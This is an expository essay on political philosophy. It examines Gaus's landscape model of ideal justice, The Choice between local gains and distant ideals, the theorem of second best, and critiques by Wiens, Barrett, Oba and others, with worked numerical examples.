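A society that can undo its mistakes can thus reasonably try for the ideal at odds that would otherwise be reckless. Reversibility also favours the sure gain, because a society that adopts A can repeal it and try for the ideal later, when it may know more, though it will then face the larger dip.

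The threshold also depends on the scores, which reformers know only roughly. If the ideal scored 80, an attempt that might leave the society stuck at 45 would need a 43 per cent chance of success. If instead the supposedly sure gain were uncertain, with a 70 per cent chance of reaching 60 and a 30 per cent chance of staying at 50, the threshold would fall to 22 per cent.

The score after a failure can make the largest difference. If a failed attempt left the society at 10, the threshold would be 56 per cent. Wilkinson has such disasters in mind when he describes the revolutionary communists who fought the gradual reforms that led to European social democracy because they feared that better conditions would reconcile workers to an unjust system. Where the revolutionaries won, tens of millions of people were killed, disappeared or starved, and the revolutionaries never created the society they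 had promised.

The calculation aims at what the philosopher David Estlund, in *Just and Juster* (2016), calls greater "expected justice". Reformers could reject that aim because an average doesn't show that the people who live through the dip may not be the ones who enjoy the ideal. Someone who thinks it wrong to impose a grave injustice on some people for the benefit of others will refuse certain gambles whatever the odds, but may still accept a dip that consists of higher taxes or slower courts.

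### Pursuing both at once

If reformers can take the local gain and work toward the ideal at the same time, they do not have to weigh one against the other. In *Gaus on Ideal Justice*, Juha Räikkä (2017) accepts that people must often choose between the two, but argues that in many cases they only seem to conflict.

He distinguishes two responses to what he calls "bad facts", which are real-world moral failings such as racist violence or bullying in schools. A *policy claim* is a recommendation for how to live with a bad fact that is taken as given, at least for now. A *removal claim* is a recommendation for how to get rid of it. Both are advice for the real world, so someone who wants to abolish an injustice can be as practical as someone who wants to soften its effects.

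In one of Räikkä's cases, a head teacher sets up one committee to find out how to end bullying and another to deal with incidents in the meantime. The meetings cost more than she expected, and neither committee finishes its work. In another case, a sports coach teaches her team to put up with a violent player, unaware that the club has already decided to move him to a different group. Räikkä's remedies are more money for the school and better communication in the club. Neither remedy requires anyone to give up on the larger goal.

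These cases illustrate his point about everyday reform, but they do not involve the kind of conflict that worries Gaus. The head teacher's two aims compete for money. In Gaus's example, a vote on public goods reduces justice because rich people can control it, and it would still do so even if the reformers had unlimited funds and shared everything they knew.

A third case comes closer. Some members of a religious sect mistreat their children. One organisation campaigns to make the mistreatment a crime, while another tries to persuade the sect to behave better and helps the children who have suffered. The second has some success, the newspapers report it, and public pressure for a new law fades. Räikkä thinks the two organisations should have coordinated their work. Coordination might have helped, but it cannot remove the conflict entirely if the public loses interest whenever conditions improve.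 The organisations would still have to delay help for some children or accept a weaker campaign.

Räikkä sees the same danger in refugee camps. Better schools and safer housing would help the people who live there now, but tolerable camps might also weaken the pressure to abolish them. He leaves open whether the two aims are compatible and whether his argument extends to large social ideals, though he suspects that situations where The Choice is unavoidable may be surprisingly rare. The four-domain example gives his suspicion some support, since the socialist there could take the sure gain first and still reach DMBM in two steps.

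### What an ideal can do without deciding the matter

Estlund disagrees with Gaus on a more basic point. In passages that Räikkä quotes, he argues that principles of justice need not describe a condition that anyone should adopt as a practical goal, and that we should not judge whether a theory of justice is true by whether people can use it. Gaus, by contrast, holds that "to think about justice is to think about where we should move". In *Na cestě k ideálu*, a Czech review of the dispute, Dufek and Mencl (2021) write that Estlund firmly believes finding the ideal is a chief aim of philosophy, whereas Gaus would give up the search for a conclusive truth about it.

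If Estlund is right, an ideal can be true and worth knowing even if no society should ever gamble on reaching it. That would answer the charge that ideal theory is worthless, but it would not help reformers who face The Choice. Gaus could accept Estlund's point and still advise them to take the sure gain.

Estlund also reviewed Gaus's book for the journal *Ethics*. In *The Ideal, the Neighborhood, and the Status Quo*, Räikkä cites that review, Estlund (2017), when he says it is unclear whether Gaus opposes every ideal and when he notes that steps that improve justice can conflict with steps toward much greater justice. How much greater affects the calculation. If the ideal scored 200 on the same scale, an attempt that might leave the society stuck at 45 would need only about a 10 per cent chance of success. Gaus's advice is therefore strongest where the ideal would be only moderately better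 than the sure gain, and weaker where present society falls far short of what is possible. But the larger the promised improvement, the more unfamiliar the society is likely to be, and the less anyone can trust the estimate.

According to Wiens, Gaus says in the book that ideal theorists must always insist on pursuing the ideal, since otherwise there would be no point in having one. Wiens finds this hasty, because an ideal might help people see what they would gain and lose by each course, and they might then decide that the local improvement is better. In his reply to the symposium, Gaus says that ideal theorists need not always choose the ideal, but must often do so if their theory is to offer significant guidance.

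The break-even calculation supports Wiens. Reformers need an estimate of the ideal's score to work out the threshold, so the ideal informs their decision even if they settle for 60. As he acknowledges, this requires a reasonably clear picture of the ideal. A rough picture is sometimes enough. If failure would leave the society stuck at 45 and nobody puts the chance of success above 10 per cent, the reformers should repeal A. If their estimates run from 10 to 60 per cent, they can use the ideal to judge what is at stake but not to decide between the two options.

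## Does the landscape model fit real institutions and real theories of justice?

The Choice can arise only if institutions depend on one another strongly enough to create separate peaks, and if people judge a society both by how just it is and by how close it is to their ideal. Economists and political scientists have studied how institutions interact, but nearly all their evidence concerns economic performance. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone reasons about ideals in the way Gaus describes.

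### Interaction on a small scale

Gaus's own evidence is the Ostroms' fieldwork on how rules depend on one another. He quotes Vincent Ostrom's conclusion that these relationships are too complex for anyone to observe the "whole picture". Gaus adds that a label like "property-owning democracy" loosely refers to many connected rules and habits, so a reform that looks like one change may be many.

In the 1990s the economists Casey Ichniowski, Kathryn Shaw and Giovanna Prennushi also studied how management practices interact inside firms, by comparing steel finishing lines. Lines that combined teamwork, incentive pay, training and job security were considerably more productive than lines with narrow jobs and close supervision, while adopting one of the new practices alone made little or no difference. In landscape terms this is closer to a plateau than a valley. Managers could introduce the practices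 one at a time without losing output, but they would never start if they expected each change to pay for itself.

### Matching and mixed economies

In *Varieties of Capitalism and Institutional Complementarities in the Political Economy*, Hall and Gingerich (2009) tested whether rich countries' economies grow faster when their institutions match. They call one institution complementary to another if its presence raises the returns from the other.

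Hall and Gingerich distinguish two ways of running a capitalist economy, market coordination and strategic coordination. Under market coordination, the American pattern, firms raise money on large stock markets, where investors watch current profits closely, and they can hire and dismiss workers easily. Under strategic coordination, the German pattern, firms own shares in one another and can raise money partly on their reputations. Unions and employers' associations coordinate wages, and workers stay longer in their jobs.

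In theory, each pattern works best when it is complete. A firm with patient investors can promise its workers secure jobs through a recession, and so use production methods that depend on experienced staff. A firm whose investors may leave after one bad year needs to be able to cut jobs or wages quickly. If a country combined impatient investors with secure jobs, its firms would be under pressure to cut costs quickly but would struggle to lay off workers.

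Hall and Gingerich used 538 yearly observations from 20 countries between 1971 and 1997. They scored each country from 0 (fully market) to 1 (fully strategic) on labour relations (L) and on corporate governance (G), which covers how firms raise money and who controls them. The United States scored 0 on both and Austria scored 1 on both. They then estimated how the scores affected annual growth per person, allowing for other influences such as a country's initial income and conditions in the world economy. With those influences at their average values, one of their models predicts a growth rate, in per cent, of

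2.99 − 2.38G − 1.78L + 4.00GL

Because of the interaction in the last term, more strategic corporate governance raises predicted growth where L is above about 0.6 and lowers it elsewhere. The results for the four extreme combinations are as follows.

| Labour relations | Corporate governance | Predicted annual growth per person |
|---|---|---|
| Market | Market | 2.99% |
| Market | Strategic | 0.61% |
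| Strategic | Market | 1.21% |
| Strategic | Strategic | 2.83% |

This is the same pattern as in the family's choice between suburb and city. Both matching economies are local optima, and changing either sphere alone slows growth. Hall and Gingerich conclude that reform in one part of an economy may backfire unless other parts change too.

How far growth dips depends on the timing of the reforms. If a fully market economy completed its labour reforms before starting on corporate governance, its predicted growth would fall to 1.21 per cent during the transition. If it reformed both gradually and in step, the same equation implies that growth would never fall below about 1.9 per cent.

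No country in the sample had either of the mixed combinations in the table. Belgium had the largest gap between its two scores, at 0.27, so the figures of 0.61 and 1.21 per cent are extrapolations. If mixed economies do badly, we would expect countries to avoid them, which would explain why the sample has none. But their absence also means that nobody has measured the bottom of the valley. Hall and Gingerich found that matching practices tend to occur together across seven areas of the economy, with correlations between 0.50 and 0.91, though they accept that many causes could produce such a pattern.

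They also scored each country's institutions only once, from data for the early 1990s, so they could not compare a country's growth before and after it changed its institutions. Some other lasting difference between the countries might explain the results. When they left out one or more of a few doubtful cases, such as Switzerland and Italy, the interaction remained positive in all 32 estimates but was not statistically significant in three.

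Other researchers have reached different results with similar data. In *Institutional Coherence and Macroeconomic Performance*, Kenworthy (2006) studied 18 affluent countries from 1974 to 2000, using Hall and Gingerich's measure of coherence and another of his own. He found little evidence that the economy or employment grew faster in countries with matching institutions.

Etzerodt and Eriksen (2017), in *Varieties of Capitalism and Varieties of Welfare State Capitalism*, extended the period to 2009, with 17 countries, and found only partial support for Hall and Gingerich. They found stronger evidence that an economy's form of coordination interacts with its welfare state. Strategically coordinated economies grew faster with generous welfare states, while market economies grew faster with small ones that leave people more dependent on their wages. This may be because firms in coordinated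 economies need industry-specific skills, which workers are more willing to learn if they can count on support when they lose their jobs. The interaction would also produce two separate peaks, but with a different pair of institutions. Here too there are few mixed cases to learn from, because countries with more strategic coordination usually have more generous welfare states.

The studies cover only about twenty countries, whose institutions change slowly, so small differences in measurement or method can change the results. They make it reasonable to believe that major economic institutions interact, and that some reforms do harm on their own but help when combined with others. But the studies are too few and too inconsistent to show how many peaks there are, let alone estimate K.

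*Institutional complementarities in the dynamic comparative analysis of capitalism* warns against treating institutions as inputs in a production function, because they are political compromises made in particular historical conditions. Gaus's use of the NK model raises a similar worry because it treats an institution as a part with the same few settings in every society. If an American state copied Germany's works councils, for example, the result might be a different institution with the same name.

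### From growth to justice

These studies measure growth and productivity rather than justice, so they bear on Gaus's claim that institutions interact but not on the justice scores that set the heights in his landscape. Hall (2015), in *Varieties of Capitalism*, points out that countries have achieved substantial growth in different ways, often with relatively equal incomes. The two matching economies in the table grow at nearly the same rate, but someone who cares about equality might consider one of them far more just.

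The same economic facts can produce a landscape of justice with a single peak. Suppose someone thinks that strategic coordination treats people more fairly, and scores an economy by adding two points to its growth rate for each strategically coordinated sphere. The fully market economy scores 2.99. Reforming labour relations alone raises the score to 3.21, because the gain in fairness outweighs the loss of growth, and reforming corporate governance as well raises it to 6.83. This way of scoring removes the dip without any change in how the institutions interact.

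How rugged a landscape is depends on people's standards of justice as well as on how institutions work. A follower of Nozick who asks only whether each law respects people's rights might see little interaction between laws. A Rawlsian would find it harder to judge each law separately, because the income of the worst-off depends on how the whole economy performs.

### How does anyone know which society is ideal?

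Gaus's model leaves open how a theorist should arrive at justice scores, and Wiens thinks this has distorted the debate. He offers this as a caution, since every model leaves something out. Comparing public health to a thermostat, for example, may help us understand how disease rates and vaccination rates affect each other. But if we thought of public health only that way, we would overlook budgets and local culture. Wiens worries that the mountain image has similarly led philosophers to neglect the question of how to justify an ideal.

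In Gaus's model, the ideal is the society with the highest score. Wiens compares this to the Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, education and income. A statistician can calculate Angola's score from Angolan data alone before comparing it with other countries. Norway ranks first because it has the highest score, not because it has won a series of head-to-head comparisons.

Gaus avoids comparing societies in pairs because the resulting rankings might be circular. If society A were better than B, B better than C, and C better than A, none of the three would be best. Wiens replies that Gaus could simply have assumed that rankings are never circular, which is less controversial than assuming that justice can be measured on a numerical scale.

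The numerical scale is still useful when reformers must decide whether to gamble on an ideal or take a sure improvement. They need to know how much better the ideal is, and a ranking gives only the order. A ranking is enough to identify local optima, because that only requires knowing which of two neighbouring societies is better.

### An ideal as the best of a limited set

Wiens offers a model of how philosophers justify an ideal. It has four components:

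- **Options.** X is the set of possible social worlds.
- **A ranking.** R orders these worlds by the theorist's evaluative principles, and *x*R*y* means that *x* is at least as good as *y*.
- **Constraints.** K is a set of assumptions about how the world works, for instance about people's motives or the available technology. S(K) is the set of worlds that satisfy them.
- **A best subset.** C(R, S(K)) contains every world in S(K) that is at least as good as all the others in S(K).

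A theory of ideal justice is then a set of principles describing what the worlds in the best subset have in common.

Constraints can change which of the family's four arrangements is best. Without any, the best is the city flat without a car, which scores 9. If one parent's job requires a car, that rules out both carless arrangements, and the best remaining option is the suburban house with a car, which scores 6. If that parent later moves to a job that doesn't require a car, the family would be wrong to keep treating the house as its ideal.

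Wiens thinks Rawls and Nozick both reason this way. Rawls looks for the best terms of cooperation among free and equal people who are committed to fairness. Nozick looks for the best solution to the biased and unreliable way people would enforce their rights without a state. Both compare model societies, Rawls openly and Nozick implicitly, and both make assumptions that exclude most possible societies from the comparison.

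On this account, an ideal is at best the highest peak in one region of the landscape. Anyone recommending that we head for it would first have to show that our society belongs in that region or should move there. Wiens's objection is therefore quite different from Gaus's. Even someone who could predict perfectly how Rawls's ideal society would work might ask why people who do not satisfy his assumptions should aim at it.

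### Gaus's reply

Gaus replies that The Choice cannot arise in Wiens's model because the model has no measure of similarity. A ranking of the family's options puts the carless flat first and the present house second, but it doesn't show that the family is stuck, because it leaves out how many changes separate the options. Gaus therefore insists on two independent measures, one of value and one of similarity.

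Wiens's constraints cannot take its place, because they separate the societies under consideration from the rest without showing which are close together. Gaus also doubts that feasibility could replace it, because he thinks that asking at each point which reform is most feasible would not order societies coherently.

Whether a model needs distances depends on the problem. Economists can explain much of what a shopper buys by ranking what the shopper can afford. But to explain where shops open along a street, as Harold Hotelling did in 1929, they also need to know how far apart the possible sites are. Gaus thinks ideal theorists are like a manufacturer trying to improve a product. Small modifications are easy to assess, but they may lead to a version that no further small change improves. Telling the manufacturer to rank every possible product and make the best one would help little, because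 nobody has designed most of them yet.

Gaus adds that Wiens makes an ideal both too easy and too hard to find. It is too easy because even a set of terrible societies may have a best member, which would then count as an ideal. Rawls wanted to know whether human beings are capable of a reasonably just society at all, and learning that one society was the best of a terrible set would not have reassured him. It is too hard because a theorist would have to compare a society with every other one that satisfies the constraints to be sure it is the best. In Gaus's view, Plato and Thomas More imagined a society in which people treated one another with full justice, and took it as their ideal without ranking all the alternatives.

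Scoring societies one at a time has an advantage. If the scale has a maximum and a society reaches it, no other society can be better, whatever the others are like. But the theorist then needs an account of full justice, and Wiens objects that the model takes that account for granted.

Gaus left it out deliberately because he wanted a model that would fit any perspective, liberal or illiberal, religious or secular, and so could not build in one view of how to score societies. Wiens accepts that this was a legitimate choice for a model of how to reach an ideal. The two models are meant for different questions, and a theorist who wants an ideal to guide reform has to answer both.

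### Is the Open Society an ideal?

Wiens also thinks Gaus failed to notice that he justifies his own Open Society in the same way other philosophers justify their ideals, because he ignored how they do it. Wiens uses his four components to reconstruct Gaus's argument. The options are possible societies. The constraints are that people see the world in deeply different ways, cannot predict the results of unfamiliar reforms, and can cooperate only if they hold one another to shared rules. Other things being equal, one society ranks above another if it accommodates diversity better or achieves more cooperation under shared rules.

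Gaus then compares ways of organising such a society. For instance, he prefers a society where people may do whatever the rules do not prohibit to one where they may do only what the rules permit, because the first leaves more room for experiment. From such comparisons, he concludes that the best societies within his constraints share the main features of the Open Society. According to Wiens, Gaus has thus found the highest peak in one region, as Rawls and Nozick did.

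In his reply, Gaus says this is an example of how Wiens's model makes ideals too easy to find. He accepts that some sets of social arrangements are such that no alternative beats them at accommodating diversity, but he does not claim that any one of them is best. This makes his proposal less specific than a blueprint, but it does not answer Wiens's point about the structure of the argument. Rawls's principles also leave open whether a just society would be capitalist or socialist.

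Whether the charge matters depends on what "ideal" means. The Open Society is an ideal in Wiens's sense. It would be an ideal in Gaus's sense only if a society's closeness to it mattered in addition to how just that society is, and Gaus's argument for the Open Society does not rely on that.

Wiens's practical questions remain, however. Reaching the Open Society might require more sacrifice than reaching a lower peak, and Gaus has not shown how a society could get there from where it is now. Gaus might reply that the Open Society is a special kind of peak because it leaves people free to explore all the others. Wiens anticipates this and answers that the Open Society would then be a peak in a different landscape, made up of strategies for moral progress, and that Gaus has not shown it to be the highest peak there. Anyone who wanted a society to give up a sure gain in justice to become more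 open would also face The Choice.

### Whose reasoning does the model describe?

Neufeld and Watson read Gaus's book as an attack on the dominant philosophers of justice of recent decades, at least in the English-speaking world. In his reply, Gaus claims only to have described "an interesting class" of ideal theories. In *Ideal Theory*, the political scientist Peter Stone (2020) thinks even this class may be empty. He argues that the model does not correspond to any contemporary theory of justice, and that Gaus has given no reason to believe a tyranny of the ideal exists.

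Stone suggests that libertarians such as Nozick judge a society only by its distance from their ideal of a minimal state and have no separate measure of justice. If he is right, every step toward the minimal state is by definition a gain in justice, so their landscape has a single peak and they never face The Choice. Gaus insists on two independent measures, so he would then have to accept that his model does not describe libertarians, even though they may seem the best candidates for it because their ideal matters so much to them.

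Rawls's theory fits the model better. Its standards of justice, such as equal liberties and the position of the worst-off, let us judge a society without asking how closely its institutions resemble the ideal ones. Rawls also wanted the ideal to guide long-term reform. But on Simmons's reading, reformers need a path to full justice, and a society could be well along that path even if its institutions didn't much resemble the ideal ones. Gaus's emphasis on similarity may therefore misdescribe what a Rawlsian cares about.

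The conflict remains even without similarity. In the eight-society example, repealing reform A raised the score but left more reforms to make before reaching full justice. Anyone who values both present justice and progress toward full justice can face that conflict, whatever the societies along the way look like. Stone's criticism therefore weakens Gaus's description of ideal theorists more than The Choice itself.

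Stone also argues that Gaus has not shown why anyone should want an ideal to work as his model suggests. Gaus's reason is that an ideal is useless if it does not orient reform. Wiens disagrees, although he too doubts that ideals can guide reform. He thinks imaginary societies can help people understand how values such as liberty and equality fit together or conflict, and he encourages philosophers to build many such models. Gaus's argument does not count against philosophers who use ideals only in this way.

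His argument applies most clearly to people who want their society to carry out their plan for a perfect one, whether or not they have a philosophical theory of justice. The revolutionary communists Wilkinson describes fit the model better than most professors do.

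## Is a society that resembles the ideal more closely a better one?

People who accept that their society will never be perfectly just often say that it should at least come as close to the ideal as it can. Rawls encouraged this view in *A Theory of Justice*, where he held that existing institutions are unjust to the extent that they depart from the ideal without sufficient reason.

The eight-society example gives a reason to doubt that closer resemblance makes a society better. Suppose the courts permanently rule out reform C. Four societies remain possible, and the one that most resembles the ideal, with both A and B, scores 40, while the one with no reforms scores 60. A theorem from economics shows that resemblance can be a poor guide on smooth landscapes as well as rugged ones.

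### The theorem of second best

Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published the theorem in 1956, proving that making markets more competitive one at a time can leave people worse off. They were responding to a common argument for free markets. Under strict conditions, perfectly competitive markets are *Pareto efficient*, which means that no change could benefit one person without harming another. Real markets rarely meet those conditions, and some economists concluded that governments should make them as competitive as possible, one at a time.

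Their proof covers any attempt to get the most of something within a limit. Let F(x₁, …, xₙ) be the value of a combination of goods, and let G(x₁, …, xₙ) = 0 describe the combinations that are possible. Fᵢ is the value that a little more of good i adds, and Gᵢ is what it costs in terms of the limit. At the best combination,

Fᵢ / Fₙ = Gᵢ / Gₙ for every good i

The left side is the rate at which good n could replace good i without changing the total value. The right side is the rate at which society can turn one into the other. If the two rates differed, society could gain by producing more of one good and less of the other.

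Suppose something prevents one of these equations from holding, so that F₁/Fₙ = k(G₁/Gₙ), where k is not 1. According to the theorem, the best combination still available will not, in general, satisfy the other equations, even if society could satisfy them.

Wiens (2015), in *Assessing Ideal Theories*, gives the example of an economy with three goods. Apples cost $3 a pound to produce and sell for $3, bananas cost $1 and sell for $1, and coconuts cost $1.50 but a monopolist sells them for $3. If the government cannot break the monopoly, keeping the other two prices equal to cost might seem sensible, so that at least two of the three are right.

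We can also use this example to work out the best price for apples. Suppose that when the price of apples rises, people buy one extra coconut for every two pounds of apples they give up, and spend the rest of the money on goods that sell at cost. An extra coconut is worth $3 to its buyer and costs $1.50 to produce, so society gains $1.50. If apples sell at cost, society loses almost nothing when someone gives up a pound, because that person valued it at about what it cost. With a small tax on apples, society therefore gains about 75 cents for every pound people give up.

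Raising the tax stops making people better off when it reaches 75 cents, because people then value the last pound of apples they give up at 75 cents more than its cost. The best price for apples is therefore $3.75, provided the government hands the revenue back. The tax makes people better off by moving a second price away from cost. If people liked to eat apples and coconuts together, the government should subsidise apples instead.

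Wiens points out that the second-best option might rank 47th among all options, because it is only the best of those still available. He also notes that Lipsey and Lancaster's informal summary went further than their proof. They wrote that the second best requires a departure from all the other conditions, but in special cases the other conditions still hold. They proved only that we cannot assume they do, so we cannot tell without looking at the details whether meeting one more condition would be an improvement.

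### What the theorem implies for targets

Several philosophers have used the theorem against ideal theory. They argue that we should not necessarily follow the principles ideal theories recommend, because those theories assume conditions that do not hold in the real world, such as citizens who all want to act justly.

Wiens thinks this misreads the theorem. Lipsey and Lancaster's equations describe the best outcome. They are results of an economic analysis, not assumptions that go into it, such as the absence of monopolies. Their counterparts in political philosophy are the principles of justice. The theorem therefore applies when a society fails to satisfy one of the principles, whatever the reason. For instance, if a society does not secure equal basic liberties, it should not necessarily try to make the worst-off as well off as possible, even though Rawls's ideal requires both. But the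 theorem does not show that a society should abandon Rawls's principles merely because some citizens lack a sense of justice.

To refute ideals as targets in this way, a critic would have to show that every ideal has at least one principle that will remain unsatisfied. Wiens thinks nobody has shown this, and he doubts that anyone could. The theorem therefore gives little reason to reject ideals as targets in general.

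A rugged landscape of justice undermines a common defence of unreachable ideals, that coming close to one is the next best thing. Defenders of a particular ideal could respond by showing that society has a good chance of reaching it. They would then need evidence about what causes present injustices and which reforms would remove them, which philosophers rarely provide. Alternatively, they could show that trying to come close would probably produce the best feasible society. But if they knew that, they would already know which society to aim for, and would learn nothing useful from its resemblance to the ideal.

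### Freedom, equality and security

Many philosophers thought the problem affected institutions but not principles. The political theorist Robert Goodin suggested that it arises mainly when we describe societies by surface features, such as a market economy or open borders, instead of by the values behind them. On this view, copying parts of an ideal constitution is risky, but it is safe to follow as many of the ideal's abstract principles as possible.

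Wiens (2019), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, argues that the theorem of second best also applies to abstract principles. He imagines someone who ranks societies by their freedom, equality and security. More of any of these makes a society better, but no society can have all three in full. The ideal is the best society overall within that limit. We can describe it by how much of each value it achieves, or by how it balances one value against another. Wiens concludes that if a society cannot achieve one of the ideal balances, it should not necessarily aim for the others.

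His numerical example of this does not quite work. He takes a society's value to be *e* × *f* × *s*, where the letters stand for equality, freedom and security, and assumes the limit *f* + *e*²*s*² = 1. The equation for the ideal balance between freedom and security, *f* = 2*e*²*s*², is then the same as the one for freedom and equality. A society that misses one balance must also miss the other, so it has no decision to make. But the general theorem does not depend on his choice of limit, and a simpler limit gives a better example.

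Suppose a society can divide 90 units of effort among the three values, and its overall value is still their product. The best division is 30 units for each. Now suppose the society always ends up with twice as much freedom as security.

| Society | Freedom | Equality | Security | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ideal | 30 | 30 | 30 | 27,000 |
| Twice as much freedom as security, with freedom and equality equal | 36 | 36 | 18 | 23,328 |
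| The best society with twice as much freedom as security | 40 | 30 | 20 | 24,000 |

The society could keep freedom and equality equal, as they are in the ideal, but it does better if it lets freedom exceed equality. The first option matches the ideal's balance between freedom and equality, while the second matches its amount of equality. Advice to stay close to the ideal is therefore not enough to decide which resemblance to preserve.

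This landscape has only one peak, and a small change in the division never changes the value much. The second-best problem is therefore separate from the problem of local optima. Even where following Sen's comparisons would lead to the peak, people who are unable to reach it can go wrong by judging societies by how closely they resemble it.

Wiens stresses that some obstacles cause no such surprise. If our society could not raise equality above 20 units, it should divide the other 70 equally between freedom and security, as in the ideal. If security took twice as many resources to provide, our society should have half as much of it and leave the other two values at 30. By contrast, an obstacle to one of the ideal balances makes the other balances unreliable.

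### Barrett's dilemma

A defender of ideals could reply that these examples rest on the wrong measure of closeness. In *Deviating from the ideal*, Barrett (2022) considers whether any measure would do better.

In a Charlie Chaplin look-alike contest, the judges rank contestants by how closely they resemble Chaplin, so a judge who had never seen him could not rank them. Barrett argues that justice does not work like this. If it did, we would need to know what a perfectly just society looks like before we could explain why one society is more just than another. Barrett's reason is that people who measure justice by distance from an ideal face a dilemma.

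If we measure a society's distance from the ideal by its institutions, resemblance is misleading. A society where nobody acted unjustly would not need courts that compensate the victims of injustice. Abolishing those courts in a real society would make it more like the ideal but less just. A defender could reply that an ideal society would keep such courts in case something went wrong. That may be right, but the same problem can arise with any institutions that work well only in combination.

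The other option is to measure distance by something that matters to justice in itself, such as how much oppression a society contains. A society that compensates victims then counts as closer to the ideal than one that does not, because it is less oppressive. But this makes the ideal redundant. To decide which of two societies is less oppressive, we have to weigh different kinds of oppression, such as censorship and forced labour, against one another. Once we can do that, we can compare the two societies directly, without referring to a perfect society that has no oppression.

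Wiens had raised a similar objection to the way theorists choose an ideal. If a theorist calls a society ideal because it realises freedom and equality better than the alternatives do, she already has a standard for comparing societies. She can use it to compare two imperfect societies without referring to the ideal.

Rawls accepted that people can recognise some injustices without an ideal. The dispute is over whether an ideal explains those judgements, and therefore whether systematic work on justice has to begin with one.

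### Values that are best in the middle

Barrett allows one exception, that an ideal would not be redundant if justice depended on something with a "sweet spot", an amount such that both more and less of it are worse. For example, someone who is most comfortable in a room at 20 degrees cannot use the rule "warmer is better" or "cooler is better" to tell whether 17 or 24 would be better. They have to know the ideal temperature and how far each alternative is from it.

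Barrett has never come across a plausible principle of justice with the same structure. Such a principle might hold that a society should have exactly five units of oppression, and that four would be as bad as six. In the proposals he has examined, the ideal always has the most of something good or the least of something bad.

Many things in politics seem to be best in the middle. A tax rate of 40 per cent, for example, may be fairer than either 10 or 90. This is because taxes have several effects, such as paying for schools and discouraging work, and the best rate is a trade-off between things we want more of or less of. We can compare two tax rates by these effects without knowing which rate is best.

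Punishment is a harder case for Barrett. A sentence for theft can be unjust because it is too long or too short, and it is difficult to say how unjust it is without some idea of the right sentence. We could put the ideal back at an extreme by saying that justice requires the smallest possible gap between the sentence people receive and the one they deserve, but we would still need to know the deserved sentence to measure the gap. So some judgements of justice may well depend on a benchmark. This benchmark is a standard for sentences, though, and does not require a picture of a perfect society, which would have no thefts to punish if everyone complied with its laws.

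### When more is always better

Approximating the ideal looks safest when we describe societies by things that are good in themselves and of which more is always better. Wiens gives a medical example from Estlund. A doctor prescribes one ounce each of two medicines and explains that, up to an ounce, more of either is always better. A patient who cannot take the full dose has no reason to fear that a partial dose will be worse than none. Similarly, a society with more freedom than another, and no less equality or security, is the better society. It is also closer to the ideal, as long as it does not exceed the ideal amount of anything.

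This reasoning works only when one option is at least as good as the other in every respect. Suppose the benefit of the medicines is the product of the two doses. A patient who takes a full ounce of one and a tenth of an ounce of the other falls short of the prescription by 0.9 ounces in total and gets a benefit of 0.1. A patient who takes half an ounce of each falls short by a full ounce but gets a benefit of 0.25. The second patient is further from the prescription but is better off.

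Another distance measure could rank this pair correctly. But to rank every pair correctly, it would have to order doses exactly as the benefit formula does, and we could then use the formula instead. The same is true of the society with 90 units of effort. More freedom, equality or security always makes it better, but it can have more of one only if it accepts less of another.

The condition can also fail because something good may do harm when other good things are missing. Estlund imagines a patient who needs three pills and would be worse off with two of them than with none. In politics, conscientious officials make a just state better but may make a tyranny worse, because they carry out its orders more efficiently. A defender of the condition can answer that conscientiousness is good only for its effects, so it does not belong on a list of things that are good in themselves.

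That answer protects the condition but makes it less useful to reformers. A legislature can change how the state recruits and trains its officials, but it cannot directly increase freedom by a chosen amount. It has to choose among institutions and predict how much freedom each would bring. Closeness to the ideal is most reliable as a sign of a better society when we measure it in goods such as freedom, but reformers usually have to measure it in institutions.

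### Approximation as a default

Oba (2024), in *Is Approximation of an Ideal Defensible?*, defends making institutions more like the ideal ones, as a default that reformers can abandon when they have evidence against it. He accepts that approximation does not always produce the best available result, but thinks the mere possibility of failure shows very little, since governments do not plan for an alien invasion just because one is possible. He argues that to discredit approximation, critics would have to show that it fails fairly often and that the failures are hard to avoid.

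Sen and Goodin argue that a society closer to the ideal is not always a better one. Oba thinks their examples do not show this, partly because so few of them involve politics. Sen observed that someone who prefers red wine to white may like a mixture of the two least of all, although the mixture is more like red wine than white wine is. Oba replies that nobody who understood wine would judge its closeness to red by colour. Goodin imagined a buyer whose ideal car is a new silver Rolls-Royce, but who would rather have a year-old black Mercedes than a new silver Ford. Oba thinks the buyer should give more weight to the make when judging how close each car is to the ideal.

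Jonathan Wolff, a political philosopher, warned that a government might adopt only one part of Ronald Dworkin's theory of equality, the idea that people are responsible for their choices, and end up with something like Margaret Thatcher's free-market policies. Oba answers that Dworkin's theory rests on equal concern for everyone, and that a government that understood this would not hold people responsible for market outcomes they could not control. Oba advises reformers to treat policies that interact, such as those on education, health and employment, as a single unit.

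These remedies help, but they require reformers to know which features matter most and which institutions interact. The more the institutions interact, the more of them reformers have to adopt together, and in the extreme case the only safe approximation is to adopt the whole ideal at once. Reformers who choose features by asking why those features matter are relying on values they could use to rank the reforms directly.

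Oba can reply that policymakers are short of time and information and need somewhere to start. A rough guide may be worth using even if it explains nothing. Checking whether a country has copied an admired institution is often easier than measuring how much oppression it contains. Barrett argues that the ideal is redundant for explaining justice, which leaves room for practical shortcuts like this.

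A shortcut still has to be reliable, so Oba looks for features where being closer to the ideal tends to mean greater justice. He imagines that Americans regard German co-determination, which gives employees seats on company boards, as their economic ideal, and that the correlation between closeness and desirability is about 0.7. Any single reform might then make things worse, but a long series should make things better. He suggests that even a much weaker correlation would be enough, as long as closeness predicts desirability better than chance.

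The eight societies show why a positive correlation may not be enough. The correlation between the number of reforms in place and the justice score is about 0.4, yet each reform lowers the score until the last one raises it to 100. Without the ideal society, the correlation is about −0.9. The overall correlation is positive only because it includes the ideal, which reformers may never reach. If they stop short of it, their society will be less just than if they had made no reforms.

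Oba's German example could go wrong in the same way, because Hall and Gingerich's estimates suggest that an American-style economy would grow more slowly if it changed only its labour relations. Oba expects institutions that fit together to make each further reform more beneficial. That may be true late in the process, but the same fit can make early reforms harmful.

Oba also argues that coming closer to an ideal may make it easier to reach and may teach people more about it. This argument does not require each step to be an improvement. Suppose the best welfare system is a universal basic income, the next best is the German system, and the worst is a negative income tax, which tops up low incomes through the tax system. A country with a negative income tax might find it easier to introduce a basic income than a country with the German system would. It could then make sense to move from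 the German system to the negative income tax, even though this would temporarily make the country less just. But here the ideal is a target and no longer a benchmark, and the country faces The Choice.

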